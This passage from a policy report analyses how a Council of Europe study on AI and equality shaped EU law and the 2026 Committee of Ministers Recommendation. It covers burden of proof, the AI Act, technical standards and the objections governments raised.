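Small deployers may also have too few applicants to show whether their systems discriminate. A letting agency might refuse four of ten minority applicants in a year and two of ten others. These rates match the lender's, but with so few people, chance could easily explain the gap. Bartoletti and Xenidis would scale the duty to a deployer's size and economic power, as the law on adjustments for disabled workers does. This would spare the agency an expensive audit, but its applicants would have less protection than those of a large landlord.

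The provider of the agency's software could test it across all its customers, so it matters who is liable. The study is inconsistent on this. In its legal analysis, it proposes holding deployers liable and asking providers to carry out impact assessments beforehand. In its recommendations, it proposes holding "users and providers" liable and extends the presumption to providers. The second version seems better because a deployer can compensate the applicant and stop using the system, but often only the provider can repair it. The study does not explain how a court should divide responsibility when a sound product goes wrong because a deployer misused it.

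### The AI Liability Directive

Bartoletti and Xenidis were encouraged by the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Courts would also have presumed that a proven breach caused the system's output.

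The Commission's proposal was more cautious than the study's. Xenidis explains that the claimant would still have had to show a breach of duty, a reasonable likelihood that the breach influenced the output, and damage caused by that output. A borrower who was refused a loan might have failed to show a breach unless the court ordered disclosure. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the study lost its main legislative model. The Belgian section of Xenidis's follow-up report still recommends writing a presumption of algorithmic bias into law, because individuals otherwise face "near-impossible evidentiary hurdles".

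### What data protection law adds

When Bartoletti and Xenidis wrote the study, they believed that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice has since held that it does. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company had refused a woman a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of her score. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the scoring company had used and how. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to an authority or court, which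 must weigh the interests on both sides.

The refused borrower could use this right to learn that her postcode lowered her score, but not that the lender refuses minority applicants twice as often as others. The explanation could still give her a reason to suspect discrimination and give an equality body a starting point for an investigation. Xenidis reports that the few existing cases on algorithms are often decided on data protection grounds rather than equality grounds.

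### The EU AI Act

Bartoletti and Xenidis criticised the draft AI Act for regulating AI much like a product. The draft gave victims no way to complain and did not require deployers to assess the effects on human rights. They also regretted that it contained no duty to promote equality.

The EU partly addressed the first two criticisms in the version of the AI Act it adopted in 2024. People can complain to the authorities that supervise the market, but according to Xenidis they do not have to investigate. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess people's credit or price life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. This duty would apply to the lender but not to an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants. The third criticism still stands. Nardocci observes that the Act mentions sex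 and gender mostly in its preamble and that no article prohibits discrimination.

The 2024 Act also partly settled the argument about sensitive data by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Xenidis notes that the exception does not cover other systems, and that it is uncertain whether equality bodies can use it.

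Xenidis is also concerned that providers can declare a system in a high-risk field harmless, since authorities do not have to check every declaration. This loophole does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not help a company that scores borrowers. If the provider of a high-risk system follows official technical standards, it is presumed to comply with the Act. Xenidis stresses that this presumption does not protect the provider under discrimination law. If it did, a system with an "acceptable" level of remaining risk under the Act could escape challenge by the people it harmed.

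In June 2026 the EU approved amendments to the AI Act. They keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and simplify obligations for smaller organisations, according to Philip Haynes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo takes the opposite view to Bartoletti and Xenidis, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She dismisses the changes as largely cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time.

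The amendments postponed the rules for credit scoring and other standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Until then, the Act does not require the refused borrower's lender to carry out the assessment that might reveal the difference in refusal rates.

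## What the study asked governments to do, and what followed

Bartoletti and Xenidis mainly asked for a non-binding Committee of Ministers Recommendation on AI and equality, to be drafted by an expert committee under the GEC and the CDADI. The Committee of Ministers adopted one on 4 March 2026. It covers most of the study's subjects but would require less of companies than Bartoletti and Xenidis wanted.

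### The four groups of measures

Bartoletti and Xenidis sort their proposals into four groups. On prevention and transparency, they want states to examine how trade secrets law limits what companies disclose, and to require providers and deployers to take reasonable steps against discrimination. On access to justice, they propose public supervision, collective claims and a fairer burden of proof. On diversity, they propose measures including positive action in the technology professions and a possible requirement for AI companies to adopt an equality strategy. The last group, on public awareness and capacity, covers digital literacy, research, and a right to learn, when someone complains of discrimination, what part an algorithm played.

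The study's recommendations are often worded more gently than its arguments. For example, states should "consider" certification and making deployers publish statistics. Some of the wording that seems diluted in the final Recommendation was therefore already in the study.

The study's firmest proposal is impact assessments. The provider of a recruitment tool would have to examine how it treats women, older people and minorities before release, and the result could determine whether the tool may enter the market. This could stop a discriminatory tool before it rejects anyone. But the provider doesn't know who will apply to each employer, and a tool that is fair to applicants for nursing jobs may be unfair to those applying for driving jobs. Employers would therefore have to repeat the assessment, and someone would have to decide how large a difference between groups should keep a tool off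 the market. Certification has the same problem, which is presumably why Bartoletti and Xenidis limit it to "well-defined uses".

With published outcome data, the borrower in the earlier example could compare refusal rates without going to court, and she could learn from a public register that the lender uses software. But the lender would still need data on ethnic origin, and applicants to a small letting agency might be identifiable from its figures.

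Another difficulty is that one refused loan is rarely worth a lawsuit. Collective claims and stronger equality bodies address this, because an organisation that represents hundreds of borrowers can spread the cost and compare their cases.

### Who writes the technical standards

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee. About 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

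A standard on bias may have to specify which groups to test, which measure to use and how much disparity to tolerate. The benefits office in the earlier example could satisfy one measure of fairness only by failing another, so whoever chooses the measure decides which claimants have a valid complaint. If engineers and company employees make that choice among themselves, private bodies are interpreting a human right. Bartoletti and Xenidis therefore want stronger legal requirements for democratic participation in standard-setting.

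Opening standards meetings to more groups may not be enough, because a small disability charity would need staff who can follow years of technical drafting, and national standards bodies cast the deciding votes. Legislators could instead decide how much disparity is acceptable and leave engineers to specify how to measure it. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has been working to make the AI Act's standards comply with discrimination law, according to the *Report of the 3rd meeting* of the Council of Europe's drafting committee.

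### Half of the top posts

Bartoletti and Xenidis also propose that women fill at least 50% of top technology posts. Elsewhere in the study, they state that EU law bars strict, automatic quotas. If the 50% is an enforceable rule, it is hard to reconcile with that statement.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. An employer may therefore favour women over equally qualified men, but can't guarantee how many women it will appoint.

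Suppose a company has ten top posts, two of them held by women, and one man leaves each year. If a woman wins every appointment, the company reaches 50% women in three years. If women win half of them, it takes about six. A three-year deadline could push the company to appoint less qualified women, which the case law does not allow.

The proposal works better as a target. A 2022 EU directive on the boards of listed companies aims for the under-represented sex to hold 40% of non-executive seats or a third of all seats, but still requires companies to compare individual candidates. But a 50% target would count only sex, although the study stresses how several grounds of discrimination combine. It would also change products slowly, since a board of women could also have approved the Finnish lender's model.

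### How the study shaped the Recommendation

Official documents show that the study influenced the drafting of the Recommendation. The Council of Europe told the drafting committee, GEC/ADI-AI, to work "based on the relevant study" and on the results of the committee responsible for the Framework Convention. The Council of Europe's consultation page, *GEC/ADI-AI*, also describes the Recommendation as building on the study.

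Bartoletti and Xenidis, who wrote the study, also took part in the drafting. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 4th meeting* (2025) lists them among the six independent experts who sat alongside the government members. Another of the six was Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote the earlier study that this one builds on.

The study's influence on individual paragraphs is harder to trace. The closest match is in paragraph 25 of the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026). It recommends that states apply their existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including a shift in the burden of proof, notably where someone alleges that a company took no preventive measures against bias. Bartoletti and Xenidis would presume algorithmic bias in that situation, but the paragraph lets states decide whether to do so.

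The drafters avoided one dispute altogether. They agreed that proxy discrimination can be direct or indirect, and chose broad language that covers both.

### What the European Commission wanted changed

In September 2025, with one drafting meeting left, the European Commission asked EU governments to support the draft Recommendation only on certain conditions. The EU has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, but its member states hold 27 of the 46 votes. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), the Commission insisted that the Recommendation should not place greater demands on providers and deployers than the AI Act does.

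Under the February consultation draft, the Council of Europe's *Projet de Recommandation du Comité des Ministres sur l’égalité et l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), states were to help ensure that AI systems are used only where appropriate. The European Commission objected to an "open-ended restriction" on AI. The drafters agreed to keep what they called the "zero question" but to allow flexibility in applying it. Under the final text, states should consider a system's risks and its potential to promote equality when judging whether its use is appropriate.

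The February draft also called on states to *ensure* that providers and deployers promote equality. The Commission opposed such new positive obligations, and under the final text states should *encourage* this action "where appropriate". The Commission also wanted the list of sensitive sectors to match the AI Act's high-risk areas or, failing that, wanted only monitoring to be recommended for other sectors. The final text puts media, advertising, sport and culture in a separate sentence about monitoring.

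The final wording closely follows the Commission's requests. The drafters also had comments from other governments and from a public consultation, so the Commission may not have caused every change.

However, in October 2025 the drafters added the paragraph on public registers. Unlike the February draft, the final preamble also acknowledges that a system can comply with AI regulation and still discriminate. This supports Xenidis's argument that compliance with the AI Act should not protect a company under discrimination law.

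| The study's proposal | The Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory equality impact assessments that could decide market entry | Human rights assessments that specifically consider equality, but no approval before sale | Weakened |
| Certification | States should consider it | Kept |
| Published statistics on outcomes | Information for authorities and, where appropriate, affected persons | Weakened |
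| Public registers | States should contribute to them, maintain them or consider creating them | Kept as an option |
| Collective claims | States should consider them | Weakened |
| Presumption of algorithmic bias | Existing rules of evidence, or possible new ones | Weakened |
| Equality strategies for AI companies | Encouragement to promote equality | Weakened |
| Women in at least 50% of top technology posts | Encouragement of gender balance, with no figure | Dropped |
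| Participation in standard-setting | States should ensure that civil society takes part | Kept |
| Use of consumer law and review of trade secrets | No provision | Dropped |

### Adoption and objections

The GEC and the CDADI approved the draft in November 2025, after negotiations among the drafters that the Council of Europe's *12th Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes as "very intense". The Committee of Ministers adopted it in March 2026 as CM/Rec(2026)1. The Council of Europe's *Decisions CM/Del/Dec(2026)1552/4.2* (2026) list no reservations, but several governments had earlier objected or sought exceptions.

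Bulgaria declared that it would interpret every reference to gender as meaning biological sex, because its Constitutional Court had rejected the idea of gender as a social construct. Under this interpretation, a Bulgarian authority might act against a recruitment tool that gives lower scores to women but overlook one that does the same to transgender applicants, even though the Recommendation lists gender identity separately.

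At Germany's request, the drafters added that states need not apply the Recommendation to activities that directly concern their national security. The same paragraph notes that states' existing human rights obligations still apply, so a discriminatory border-control system could breach Article 14. But a government could cite the exemption to avoid assessing the system or entering it in a register.

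Italy abstained on paragraph 12, which in the final text covers "inclusive and transformative" uses of AI. It also challenged the idea of intersectional discrimination in a statement on a separate Council of Europe study. It argued that a list of predefined combinations of grounds will always miss someone, and that courts can more easily treat several grounds as cumulative.

Judges can recognise a combination of grounds without a fixed list, though Italy is right that such a list would leave gaps. Adding up separate grounds could also miss a case like the German shopper's, which depended on age and sex together. The Recommendation refers to "multiple and intersectional" discrimination, which allows either approach.

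In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), the EU agreed not to oppose the Recommendation as long as nobody added measures that went beyond the AI Act's obligations for companies. The EU based this decision on its power to regulate the internal market. Hungary objected in a statement to the Council of the European Union, arguing that the correct basis was the power to combat discrimination. EU measures under that power normally require unanimity, so using it might have given Hungary a veto. Bulgaria abstained in the EU vote.

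### Stronger equality bodies

Equality bodies gained more in these years than the others the study was meant to help, partly because of binding EU law. In 2024 the EU adopted two directives that set minimum standards for equality bodies' independence, resources and powers, and gave member states until June 2026 to put them into national law. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Commission's proposal connects the directives with the Recommendation's provisions on funding, investigations and support for victims in court. The drafters had revised their chapter on oversight to fit the directives.

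Under the Council of Europe's text, states should ensure that equality bodies have enough money, staff and technical support. Where national law allows, these bodies should also be able to sue in their own name in the public interest. This matters for automated decisions because people often don't know that such decisions have harmed them. States should also consider giving equality bodies the right to test AI systems, which would help where a company refuses to release its figures.

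The *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* followed in 2026, with support from the Council of Europe and the EU. BABL AI's *European Guidelines Aim to Help Equality Bodies Address AI-Driven Discrimination* describes them as a practical roadmap for regulators and oversight bodies dealing with AI in areas such as welfare, policing and employment. An equality body with the legal power to investigate but no staff who understand models will need guidance like this, along with the assessment method published in September 2026.

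The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, has taken up related questions. It adopted a resolution on AI and migration in October 2025 and was preparing a report on AI and gender equality at the time. In late 2026 one of its committees called for stronger safeguards. The Assembly can put pressure on governments but can't compel them to act.

### How others received the study

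The most substantial responses to the study came from the institutions that negotiated the Recommendation. The European Commission set out the study's four groups of measures, then argued for narrower duties on companies. Xenidis, who co-wrote the study, develops several of its legal arguments in a 2025 report, which is therefore hardly an independent response.

Published criticism of the study is scarce. EuroDIG's 2025 workshop programme, *AI & non-discrimination in digital spaces*, lists it as further reading, so people working on internet policy knew of the study, but the listing doesn't show what they thought of it. Coverage of the Recommendation has been mostly descriptive, as in CADE's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality*.

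Equality bodies engaged more closely with the Framework Convention. While the treaty was in draft, Equinet and the network of national human rights institutions argued that it lacked sufficient safeguards, according to Equinet's *Safeguarding equality in Europe*. Equinet (2024) later supported a binding framework but regretted that the final text omitted elements governments had already agreed on. The study had also expressed hope for a strong treaty, so this criticism was directed at governments' actions rather than at the study.

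### Binding law or a non-binding standard

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention in May 2024. Article 10 requires the parties to have measures to ensure that activities involving AI systems respect equality and the ban on discrimination. It also commits them to measures aimed at overcoming inequality, in line with their existing human rights obligations.

By September 2025 the EU and 15 states had signed the treaty, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Canada, Japan and the United States. Signing alone does not make a state a party, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Council of Europe AI Convention* that the EU was still deciding whether to join in early 2026, when two European Parliament committees recommended that it do so.

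The best argument for binding law is that governments can ignore advice when following it becomes expensive. A ministry that wants a cheap fraud-detection system has little reason to publish an unfavourable assessment if nobody can force it to. A binding rule gives courts something to enforce and protects careful companies from competitors that skip the work.

The binding treaty, however, requires parties to apply its obligations in full only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may instead take "other appropriate measures". The private lender that refused the borrower might therefore face few specific duties under the treaty.

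The non-binding Recommendation covers private lenders directly and in more detail, and it applies in countries that never sign the treaty. It can also have legal effects, because the European Court of Human Rights uses such texts to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, as it acknowledged in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). The EU expects the Recommendation to influence technical standards and codes of practice under the AI Act, because the Act requires drafters to take international standards or approaches into account. Hungary disputed this, arguing that such general references give the Recommendation no decisive influence.

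The EU's governments treated the non-binding Recommendation as something that might acquire legal force, and made sure that it did not exceed their existing law on companies. This made it less ambitious than a non-binding text could in principle be, since governments risk less by agreeing to one. It therefore adds little to the duties of providers and deployers in the EU, although it recommends that EU governments do more on evidence, legal aid and oversight. It could matter more in the 19 member states outside the EU, if they act on it.

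Whether governments act will depend partly on follow-up. The CDADI has set up a working group on equality and AI with members from seven states, and plans to compile promising practices or tools for national authorities by the end of 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*. The February 2025 draft would have required governments to report on their progress five years after adoption. The final text requires reviews "at regular intervals" but sets no date for the first.
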